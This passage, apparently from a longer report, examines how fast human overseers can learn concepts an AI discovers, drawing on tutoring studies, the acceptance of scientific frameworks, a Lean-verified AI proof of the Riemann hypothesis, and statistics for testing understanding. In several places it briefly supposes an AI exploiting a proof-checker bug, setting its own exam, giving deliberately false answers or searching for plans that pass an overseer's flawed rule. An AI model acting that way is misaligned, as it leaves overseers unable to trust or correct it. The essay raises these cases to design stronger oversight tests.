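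The tutor gave recruits a fault to repair, tracked each step and asked them to explain why something had or hadn't worked, even when they were right. It rarely gave them the correct answer or a direct hint. The course ran eight hours a day for a total of about 640 hours, including 160 hours of study sessions led by Navy instructors.

Developing the course took much longer. DARPA chose 24 experts who were also good at tutoring one-on-one, recorded them teaching recruits, and used the recordings to design the software. The first week of the course was ready by April 2009, but the evaluators didn't test a complete version until spring 2012. The project lost its main security tutor early on, so recruits learned much of that subject from lectures. In the security exercise, they did no better than the classroom graduates.

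People who already know the field may need much less time. Fletcher and Morrison describe an earlier program called Sherlock, which taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment. In 20 to 25 hours, the technicians improved at difficult and rare problems about as much as they would have in four years on the job.

### Learning to judge as experts do

The ShadowBox training method aims to teach judgement directly. The learner reads a realistic scenario that pauses at several decision points. At each one, they rank the options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, without the experts having to be present.

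Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, used this method to teach about 60 Marines how to win the trust of civilians. The Marines worked through four situations in about three hours. In the last one, those who had seen the experts' answers agreed with the panel's first choice 59% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had worked without feedback, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. In a second study, 30 soldiers improved from 48% to 58% in an average of 47 minutes, but there was no comparison group.

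Someone can agree with a panel of experts without judging well. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five because their answers didn't fit the trust-building approach the course was supposed to teach. The Marines may therefore have learned a point of view without getting better at their jobs, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they didn't test job performance.

The Marines also faced little pressure, since they were filling in booklets in a classroom. The Navy recruits' troubleshooting was more realistic, but they too worked in classrooms, without the other duties they would have had at sea. There is good evidence that people can quickly learn to recognise and apply concepts, but much less evidence that they can quickly learn to use them to make judgements under pressure.

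### How long the learning lasts

An overseer might not need a concept until months after studying it. *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills* followed 203 medical students after an online tutorial that raised their average score from 52.7 to 68.4. Scores fell from 67.4 to 60.2 among students retested after two to four weeks, and from 71.4 to 60.8 among those retested after 10 to 12 weeks. These drops equal nearly half and about two-thirds of the average 15.7-point gain.

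The people in Krasne and colleagues' study seem to have remembered more. About a year after the training, they were still faster and more accurate than others at the same stage who hadn't done it, although the difference in accuracy wasn't significant for the most senior trainees. One likely reason is that they had to keep training until they had mastered every category. Hoffman and Feltovich say that the best predictor of how much skill people keep after a break is the level they reached before it, including any practice beyond the point where they first succeeded.

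The Digital Tutor's benefits may last too. In a later project, 97 mostly unemployed veterans took an 18-week version of the course. Six months after they finished, all but one of those who had looked for IT work had found it. This suggests that employers thought the veterans had learned something useful, though getting a job isn't a test of skill.

### Limits of practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson attributed expertise largely to deliberate practice, working on tasks just beyond your current ability and using feedback to improve. The training methods that worked best here have much in common with deliberate practice. But people who do the same practice can reach very different levels of skill. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, nine people tended to get better during training and six tended to get worse. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw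 the experts' answers agreed with the experts less in the last situation than in the first.

General ability accounts for some of these differences. Scores on the military's entrance test explained about 37% of the variation in the Digital Tutor graduates' written test scores. Fletcher and Morrison also cite evidence that the fastest learners learn at least four times as quickly as the slowest, and that prior knowledge explains much of the gap. Choosing overseers for their ability and prior knowledge could therefore save more time than improving the lessons.

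An overseer who masters one concept won't necessarily learn the next one faster. People carry some learning over to new cases of the same kind. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) found in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* that novices who practised finding tumours also improved on X-rays they hadn't seen before. Carrying learning over to a different field is much harder. Computer-based brain training makes people better at the tasks they practise but has little effect on other abilities, and the review *Cognitive Training* calls the subject "a field in search of a phenomenon". A panel that had learned to judge power grids would probably have to learn to judge a drug trial from scratch.

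Existing beliefs can also hinder learning. Hoffman and Feltovich warn that people who first learn a simplified version of a complex subject can be left with serious misunderstandings that prevent them from learning a more accurate one. Klein and Borders draw on a theory that experts keep a way of thinking that has worked for them until something, such as a serious failure, makes them question it. An experienced overseer may therefore have more to unlearn than a novice.

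A misunderstanding is especially hard to correct when someone has put a thing in the wrong category. Snow's critics were thinking in chemical terms, so more facts about dilution would have made them more confident that he was wrong. They first had to accept that the cause of cholera might be alive.

### Trials of AI tutors

An overseer who needs hundreds of hours of individual teaching will probably get most of it from an AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solved problems together and got feedback from an instructor. The 194 Harvard physics students in the trial each tried both, with a different topic each week. They learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the tutor encouraged students to attempt each problem before seeing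 the answer and used the same activities and feedback notes as the class. This makes the comparison fairly convincing, but it covered only two topics, surface tension and fluid flow.

AI can also help when a human tutor stays in charge. *Research Notes* describes two randomised trials of AI in live maths tutoring by text chat, and both found that it can improve students' results. In one, researchers from Google and Eedi Labs tested a system called LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15. LearnLM drafted replies to the students' questions, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before sending it.

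The students in these trials had either carefully planned lessons or a human tutor checking the AI's replies. According to KQED, the Harvard researchers argue that students who use ChatGPT without guidance can finish assignments without thinking critically, so overseers would probably need planned lessons too. But if only the AI understands the concept, no human tutor can check its replies.

AI tutors also compare fairly well with human experts in teaching practical skills to adults. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined trials in which people practised simulated surgery. Learners did equally well with AI and human teachers on one measure and slightly better with the AI on another, although the AI distracted them more.

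### What changes when the concept is new

All these studies taught things that human experts already knew, so the teachers knew what to include and could find out which mistakes beginners make. The examiners usually had reliable answers too. For example, surgeons had confirmed every fracture in Chen and colleagues' X-rays. If only an AI has a concept, the AI will have to plan the course, supply the practice cases and mark the answers, and it may have no earlier students to learn from. The Navy recruits' poor results in security suggest how badly training can go without an expert tutor.

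An overseer has some advantages over the people in these studies. They need only the concepts that matter for one plan, and they don't have to carry the plan out. An AI could also prepare a course in much less than the three years the Digital Tutor took to develop.

The times below are estimated from these studies. Nobody has measured how long it takes to learn concepts that are new to everyone. The estimates assume that a person can learn the concept, that a good course already exists, and that the learner is motivated.

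| | Expert in a closely related field | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the concept | 1 to 10 hours | A few hours to several weeks |
| Apply it to new problems | 20 to 100 hours | 600 to 2,500 hours |
| Judge with it under pressure | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 10 years |

The shortest times for applying a concept come from Sherlock and the Digital Tutor. The longest are about four times as long, to allow for slow learners and an untested course. The times for recognising a concept start from the X-ray and ECG training, with extra time for concepts that are harder to see. The bottom row is the least certain, because it relies mainly on the ten-year rule and a guess about how far practice with difficult cases could shorten that time. An expert who has to give up a mistaken belief could take longer than any of these times.

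By this estimate, a month of full-time study (about 160 hours) is enough for an expert in a related field to learn to apply a new concept, while a novice would probably only learn to recognise it.

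## How long do scientific communities take to accept a new framework?

A month of study might teach one expert to apply a new concept, but a single trained overseer would be a weak safeguard for a drug trial or a power grid. If nobody else understands the concept, nobody else can tell whether the overseer misunderstood it, missed something or took a bribe. Scientific communities deal with this problem by having many members who know a subject well enough to catch each other's mistakes.

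Adding people to a panel helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five members judges a plan correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if all five learned the concept from the same AI and the lesson contained an error, they may all make the same mistake, and the panel will do no better than one person. Members of a scientific community learn their subject in different places, and they can earn recognition by proving a colleague wrong. Building such a community takes longer than teaching one person, and historians and philosophers disagree about why.

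### Conversion, coherence and evidence

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. He thought rival paradigms are partly incommensurable, meaning that their supporters have no neutral language for comparing them. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, so anyone who called the earth a planet seemed to be misusing the word. Rivals can also disagree about what a theory has to explain. Many of Newton's critics asked what mechanism produced gravity, but later physicists largely stopped asking.

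Kuhn therefore compared a change of paradigm to a conversion. Arguments can encourage such a change but can't force it, because each side's arguments rely partly on its own standards. For example, the inspector Sutherland could state Snow's view of cholera accurately, but he took it as one more warning about impure water.

Kuhn later compared understanding a rival theory to learning a foreign language. You can become fluent without a word-for-word translation and without sharing the speakers' beliefs. An overseer needs this kind of fluency in the AI's concepts. Converting to the AI's framework could even be a disadvantage, since someone who can think in both the old terms and the new ones is better placed to notice where the new ones fail.

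The philosopher Paul Thagard offered a less mysterious account in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992). He argued that people accept whichever set of beliefs has the most explanatory coherence, and he wrote a program called ECHO to show how this could work:

1. Each hypothesis and each observation becomes a point in a network.
2. A positive link joins a hypothesis to anything it helps to explain. The link is weaker if the explanation needs many other hypotheses.
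3. A negative link joins hypotheses that contradict each other.
4. Observations get some support of their own, so that a neat theory can't simply ignore them.
5. Support flows along the links until it stops changing, and the program accepts the hypotheses that end up with positive scores.

Both bad air and infected water could explain the deaths around Broad Street, but only infected water could explain the widow's death in Hampstead. From those observations alone, ECHO would favour Snow's hypothesis. But the Board of Health's committee also had years of reports that low-lying, foul-smelling districts suffered most, and it linked all of them to bad air, so one odd death had little effect on its network of beliefs. On Thagard's account, evidence can accumulate for a long time without changing anyone's mind, and then many beliefs change at once. This would feel like a conversion even though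 it came from weighing evidence. ECHO's weakness is that somebody has to specify which hypotheses explain which observations, and the two sides often disagree about exactly that.

A simpler view is that scientists accept a theory when ordinary evidence for it becomes strong enough. Suppose one geologist thinks it 1% likely that the continents move, and another thinks it 20% likely. Both then see a result that is 100 times more likely if the continents move than if they don't. The first should now think it about 50% likely that they move, and the second 96%. A second independent result of the same strength should bring both to at least 99%. Neither geologist had to convert, although Kuhn could reply that they had to agree on how surprising each result was.

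### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck's view was more pessimistic than any of these accounts. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, overseers with established views would be almost impossible to teach, and a new concept would take decades to spread.

If Planck's claim is right, older scientists should be slower to accept new theories. David Hull and two colleagues found in 1978 that age made only a small difference to how scientists responded to evolution in the years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. So Planck's claim looks wrong as a general rule about individuals.

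Powerful scientists can still hold back a field. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2019 that when a leading life scientist died, their collaborators soon published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published more. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that outsiders avoid a field while one person dominates it. It doesn't show that the dead scientists had rejected good ideas, or that anyone changed their mind. The first few people to learn an AI's concept could become similarly dominant, because everyone else would have to rely on them for a while.

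### What has sped acceptance up

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. He pointed to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but he couldn't convincingly explain what moved the continents, and most geologists rejected the idea for about 50 years. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side. By 1966, measurements from ships had shown a strikingly symmetrical pattern, and most geologists accepted continental drift within a few years. A precise prediction that they could check with their own instruments persuaded them more than decades of argument had. An AI that wanted to teach a concept honestly could look for similar predictions that people can easily test and on which the old and new ideas disagree.

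Relativity spread differently, because physicists needed new skills to use it. In *Masters of Theory* (2003), the historian Andrew Warwick describes how Cambridge mathematicians trained for years to solve problems in the tradition of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Some of them read Einstein's 1905 paper as a contribution to a theory of electrons and the ether that they were already working on. General relativity needed mathematics that few people in Britain knew. Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, learned it during the First World War with help from the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter, and then taught it to others. So besides the published papers, Cambridge needed someone who had mastered the theory and could train people to work with it.

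David Kaiser makes a similar point in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) about Feynman diagrams, simple drawings that help physicists keep track of long calculations about particles. Richard Feynman presented them in 1948 to a group of leading physicists, who were mostly baffled. Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method by talking to Feynman, worked out clear rules for it and taught them to young researchers in Princeton. The researchers took the diagrams to their next jobs and taught their own students. Soviet physicists, who had little contact with this group, were slower to start using the diagrams.

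Two proofs in mathematics show how much the acceptance of a new idea depends on the person who has it. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers that proved the Poincaré conjecture, which says that any finite three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a deformed sphere. The papers totalled about 70 pages and left out many details. But they built on a programme that specialists already knew, and Perelman travelled to the United States to lecture and answer questions. By 2006, three groups had written out the argument in full, and experts accepted it.

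In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted papers totaling more than 500 pages in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. He had developed a new vocabulary over many years and mostly declined to lecture on it abroad. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one key step had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal he edited published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision, and the dispute continued.

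Overseers could easily be in the same position. If capable people study an AI's concept for months and still can't follow a step, either the concept is too hard for them or the step is wrong, and the AI can claim the concept is too hard in both cases.

### A proof that nobody had read

The closest current case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the number of primes up to n is very close to what you would expect if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n.

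Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no paper. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

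The next day, mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean certified that the proof was correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons:

- The code proves a formal version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
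- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched the one in the library.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The last check matters because an AI might find a bug in Lean and use it to prove something false. One of the independent programs checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the result before any of them could explain it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted in McBurnett's (2026) *After the heroes*.

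### Generating a proof and digesting it

Three months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had described how this could happen. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao expects the last to remain the slowest and considers it the most valuable, because this is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

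On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. All three came with Lean proofs. A proof that the Euler equations for an idealised fluid can break down in finite time came first, and Alpöge and two colleagues had written it up for people to read. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids more closely, came second, and the Riemann proof came last. The general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up.

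Dyson would have recognized one advantage of the Euler result. Before Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved an easier version in September, they had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone. They were also extending an approach other mathematicians had developed. Disproofs, too, can be easier to understand, because one counterexample is enough and people can study it directly. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*).

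Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas of the Riemann proof and reconstruct them for themselves, but they have started quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that was already tracking checks of the proof on the day of release, divides the argument into three parts. The first, which is the hard part, uses number theory to put a limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses standard analysis to show that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of a particular line. The third uses a symmetry of the function to show that all the relevant zeros lie exactly on that line.

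According to McBurnett, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code within ten days to about 300,000 lines, 58 times shorter than the original. Michael Rubinstein directed several AI models to write a 265-page explanation, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola worked with Claude to produce a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust.

This is much faster than anything in Perelman's case, so "years" may be too pessimistic. But AI models wrote much of this material, and a readable explanation doesn't mean that anyone has understood the proof. Tao warns that AI writing often explains trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. Even a very smooth explanation can be hard to learn from, because it lacks the signs of struggle that human authors tend to leave, which help readers see where to slow down.

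The explanation might also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result didn't match the written proof. An overseer who learns from an AI's explanation faces the same risk, because even a clear explanation of a sound plan may have little to do with why the plan works.

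The Riemann proof may not contain a new concept to teach. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. If so, the proof is hard to judge mainly because of its length. Alpöge thinks the difficulty shows that people still lack the right concepts, and that better definitions would remove it. Both could be right, since an AI may prove a result with an enormous argument in familiar terms, and people may then have to invent the concept that makes the argument short enough to understand.

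They may not bother, though. In September, before anyone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer itself has little practical use, since engineers already know how well their simulations of fluids work. Much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it.

### When checking can replace understanding

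Tao suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from. These standards are reasonable for mathematics as a way of learning about the world, but someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the computer's verification.

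Formal checking can also settle disputes that would otherwise last for years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, and within ten days they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. By comparison, the dispute over one step of Mochizuki's proof took years to reach a stalemate. Because Masullo's readers had to spell out every step for a computer, nobody could answer an objection by saying that the critic didn't understand.

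The work also needed much less personal contact than Feynman diagrams had. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. Strangers can divide up a formal proof because the computer checks each contribution. A tool like this would greatly help a panel of overseers who had to judge a plan in a month.

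Few plans come with a proof that a computer can check, because the checker needs an exact statement of what to prove. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and number theorists had vetted the Lean version of the statement before Claude's proof existed. Parts of some plans can also be stated exactly. An AI that designs a power grid might prove that, if a particular model of the grid is accurate, its control software will never overload a line. But a Lean proof can't show that the model matches the real grid, or that the overseers have thought of everything that could go wrong.

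The cholera-era council would have had this problem. It could have received a flawless proof that the new well met the council's limits on colour, smell and organic solids, and it wouldn't have known what else to ask for.

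## How can we test that a taught concept is real and understood?

Suppose an AI has taught the councillors what else to ask about a well. Their feeling that they understand is poor evidence that they do, because people tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work.

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment, in which people rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film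 plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people in total. Expertise doesn't seem to remove it, and *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) suggests that scientists may not be so different from everyone else.

Teaching may even make the illusion of understanding worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to it when someone explains things to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. An overseer who has just finished an AI's course is at risk of both.

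Asking overseers to explain a concept in writing is an easy way to reduce their overconfidence. But a good explanation is weak evidence of understanding, since the inspector Sutherland could state Snow's view accurately and still draw the wrong consequences from it. A better test is to ask overseers to make predictions about held-out cases.

### Predicting the AI and predicting the world

The councillors could predict whether the AI will call a new well safe and whether the people who drink from it will stay healthy. If they can predict the AI's answers, the AI has taught them its concept. If the concept also helps them predict who falls ill, it tracks something real in the world.

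People can pass the first test with a concept that is unrelated to the outcome that matters. Suppose the AI calls a well safe whenever workmen dug it in a dry year, which has no bearing on cholera. The councillors could learn this rule in a minute and predict the AI's verdict on every well, but they would predict illness no better than chance.

The first kind of test measures what researchers call simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows why this isn't enough. An explanation derived only from the model can help people predict its answers. But the paper proves that once people can see those answers, such an explanation can't teach them anything more about the truth or the model's errors unless they bring some knowledge of the subject themselves.

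In one example, an alien who can't read any human language sorts articles by topic. If the model highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts articles containing that string of symbols under sport, but the alien still can't tell whether the model is right.

The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give. An AI that deliberately gives false answers breaks this assumption, so an explanation based on its internal activity could reveal more than its answers do. Overseers also know more than the alien, but when they lack the necessary concept, they are in much the same position.

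One solution is to add evidence about the world to the lesson. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. There is a reason for this, though it looks as silly as the dry-year rule. The fake reviews in the data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A teacher could report how often the model is right when it relies on that word, which would help the learner tell a strange but real concept from a useless one.

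Predicting the AI perfectly can be a bad sign. If an AI is right about 90% of plans and an overseer always agrees with it, the overseer will miss every mistake. If the overseer agrees with 95% of the AI's yes-or-no verdicts, their accuracy could be from 85% to 95%, depending on whether they disagree when the AI is right or when it is wrong.

The first test is still useful because the AI can answer thousands of cases in minutes, whereas finding out who falls ill takes months. If the councillors fail the first test, the lesson needs more work. If they pass it but fail the second, the concept itself is probably flawed. Schut and colleagues used the first kind of test when they scored grandmasters on whether their moves matched AlphaZero's, although AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its moves work.

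The second test needs a comparison group that hasn't had the lesson. A councillor could use the old idea of impurity to rank London's water companies fairly well, and so get a respectable score without learning anything new.

### How many cases are enough?

If an overseer is wrong about a fraction p of cases, the chance that they get n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

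p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. It falls slowly as the test gets longer:

| Cases, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The grandmasters had about four new puzzles per concept, so at 95% confidence, even a perfect score on one concept could not have ruled out an error rate as high as 53%. An overseer needs 59 cases without a mistake to show with the same confidence that their error rate is below 5%, or 93 cases if they get one wrong.

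The cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine wells fed by the same contaminated stream are closer to one case than to 59.

An overseer can score well overall and still be useless. If 5% of wells are dangerous, a councillor who approves every well will be right 95% of the time. The examiner therefore needs a separate bound on the councillor's error rate for dangerous wells, which takes 59 dangerous wells. The examiner also needs 59 safe wells to check that the councillor doesn't reject everything. At ten minutes each, the 118 cases would take about 20 hours, or an eighth of a month's full-time study.

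Guessing matters most in short tests. Someone who tosses a coin will get all four answers right on a four-question yes-or-no test one time in 16. Guessing still inflates scores in longer tests. A person who knows 60% of the yes-or-no answers and guesses the rest will average 80%. Questions with more possible answers reduce this problem, and a chess puzzle, with dozens of legal moves, almost removes it.

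Repeated attempts weaken the test too. An overseer with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 59 cases right. With ten attempts on fresh cases, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 39%. To keep that chance at 5% over ten attempts, each test needs 104 cases. The same correction applies if a developer trains ten overseers and appoints whichever one passes. Reusing the same cases would be worse, because people could memorise the answers.

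### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Most experiments have used the first kind of test, and the results are mixed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions from trained undergraduates about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In forward simulation, students predicted the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an altered version of that input.

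The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, the explanations covered different inputs from the test, so they couldn't give away the answers. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs well just by knowing the correct ones.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. Listing the features that most influenced each answer raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and showing a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by nearly 10. Even these results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. They also found no evidence that students did better with explanations they rated more highly.

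Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people who always see the explanations second, as in this kind of design, might improve through practice alone. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and gave different groups different explanations of an image classifier. Participants studied 15 images in three sessions and took a short test without explanations after each session. Some saw heatmaps of the regions that influenced the classifier. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

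The results of the last test were:

| | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Six real heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background | 63% | 61% | 68% to 84% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 79% | 80% | 80% to 86% |
| Two species of fox, where the classifier was often wrong | 59% | 49% | 54% to 63% |

The leaf task is closest to teaching, because non-experts had to learn a strategy that the classifier discovered. Three of the methods helped significantly there. None did on the fox task, which is worrying because overseers most need to understand an AI when it makes mistakes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters.

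Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations can also mislead people. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

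On yes-or-no questions like these, the models' answers matched what people inferred from the explanations about 80% of the time, counting only questions that the explanation seemed to settle. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training an AI to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations informative.

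More recent studies haven't found much larger benefits. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, a gain that could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

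The volunteers' comments suggest why the benefit was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no effect on GPT-4's answer. The kind of task may also matter. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extended the test to longer written answers and found that explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones.

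*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a model's explanations on five other language models instead of people. The original explanations didn't help any of the five predict the model's behaviour. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

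Results like these may not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can also predict correctly without using the explanation, so a good score doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

These experiments show that learners' confidence and approval are no substitute for a test. They don't show that weeks of teaching by a current AI would fail, because all of them tested brief explanations and many used models that are now old.

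### What a good score can miss

Whoever chooses the cases has a lot of control over the score. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy before they saw any explanation ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. An AI that set its own exam could make almost any lesson look successful, so someone independent should draw the cases at random from those the overseer is likely to face. The examiner also needs correct answers that don't come from the AI, which could mean following hundreds of households for a season. Getting those answers is likely to be the most expensive part of the exam.

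Even a random sample supports conclusions only about cases like those in it. A councillor who correctly judges 59 shallow wells might still misjudge a reservoir. The examiner can check for this by leaving whole categories, such as rivers or reservoirs, out of the lessons and using them only in the test. But the effective sample size is then closer to the number of categories than to the number of cases. If the overseer succeeds in all five unfamiliar categories, the upper bound on the share of new categories in which they fail is still 45%. The teacher also can't use those categories as examples.

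Random plans are a poor test of whether people can recognize rare disasters. If one plan in 1,000 would cause a disaster, a random set of 59 plans has a 94% chance of containing no disastrous plans. Finding 59 disastrous plans would take about 59,000 random ones. The examiner could instead invent disastrous plans, or generate them with a simulator, and mix them with ordinary ones. This makes the test practical, but people can invent only the disasters they can imagine, and a simulator can be wrong about the same things as its designers.

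Testing mostly on disasters also hides how many false alarms an overseer would raise in practice. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of disastrous plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. If one in 1,000 real plans is disastrous, they would probably reject it and about 50 harmless plans, and somebody would have to review all of those rejections.

Some outcomes take too long to appear to be useful in a test. If a new pipe material starts to poison people after 20 years, the examiner can't wait to see whether the overseer judged it correctly. The examiner can instead test the overseer on old decisions whose results are known, and hide those results from the overseer. But the AI may have learned the results during its training and built the lesson to fit them, so the examiner needs records that the AI has never had access to. Old records also can't cover materials that didn't exist when the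 records were made.

Another option is to use an early sign, such as traces of metal in the water after six months. This is faster, but someone has to show that the sign predicts the illness. Trying the pipes in one street first would give more direct evidence, but it would take longer and put the people who live there at some risk.

Overseers can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose nearly all the contaminated wells in a town are near churches, because the oldest houses and their leaking cesspools are there. A councillor might learn to reject wells near churches. If this rule gives the right answer for 99% of wells, the councillor has a 55% chance of a perfect score on 59 random cases. Telling huskies from wolves by the background is the same kind of mistake. An AI that searches for plans the councillor will approve could find the 1% of wells where the rule fails.

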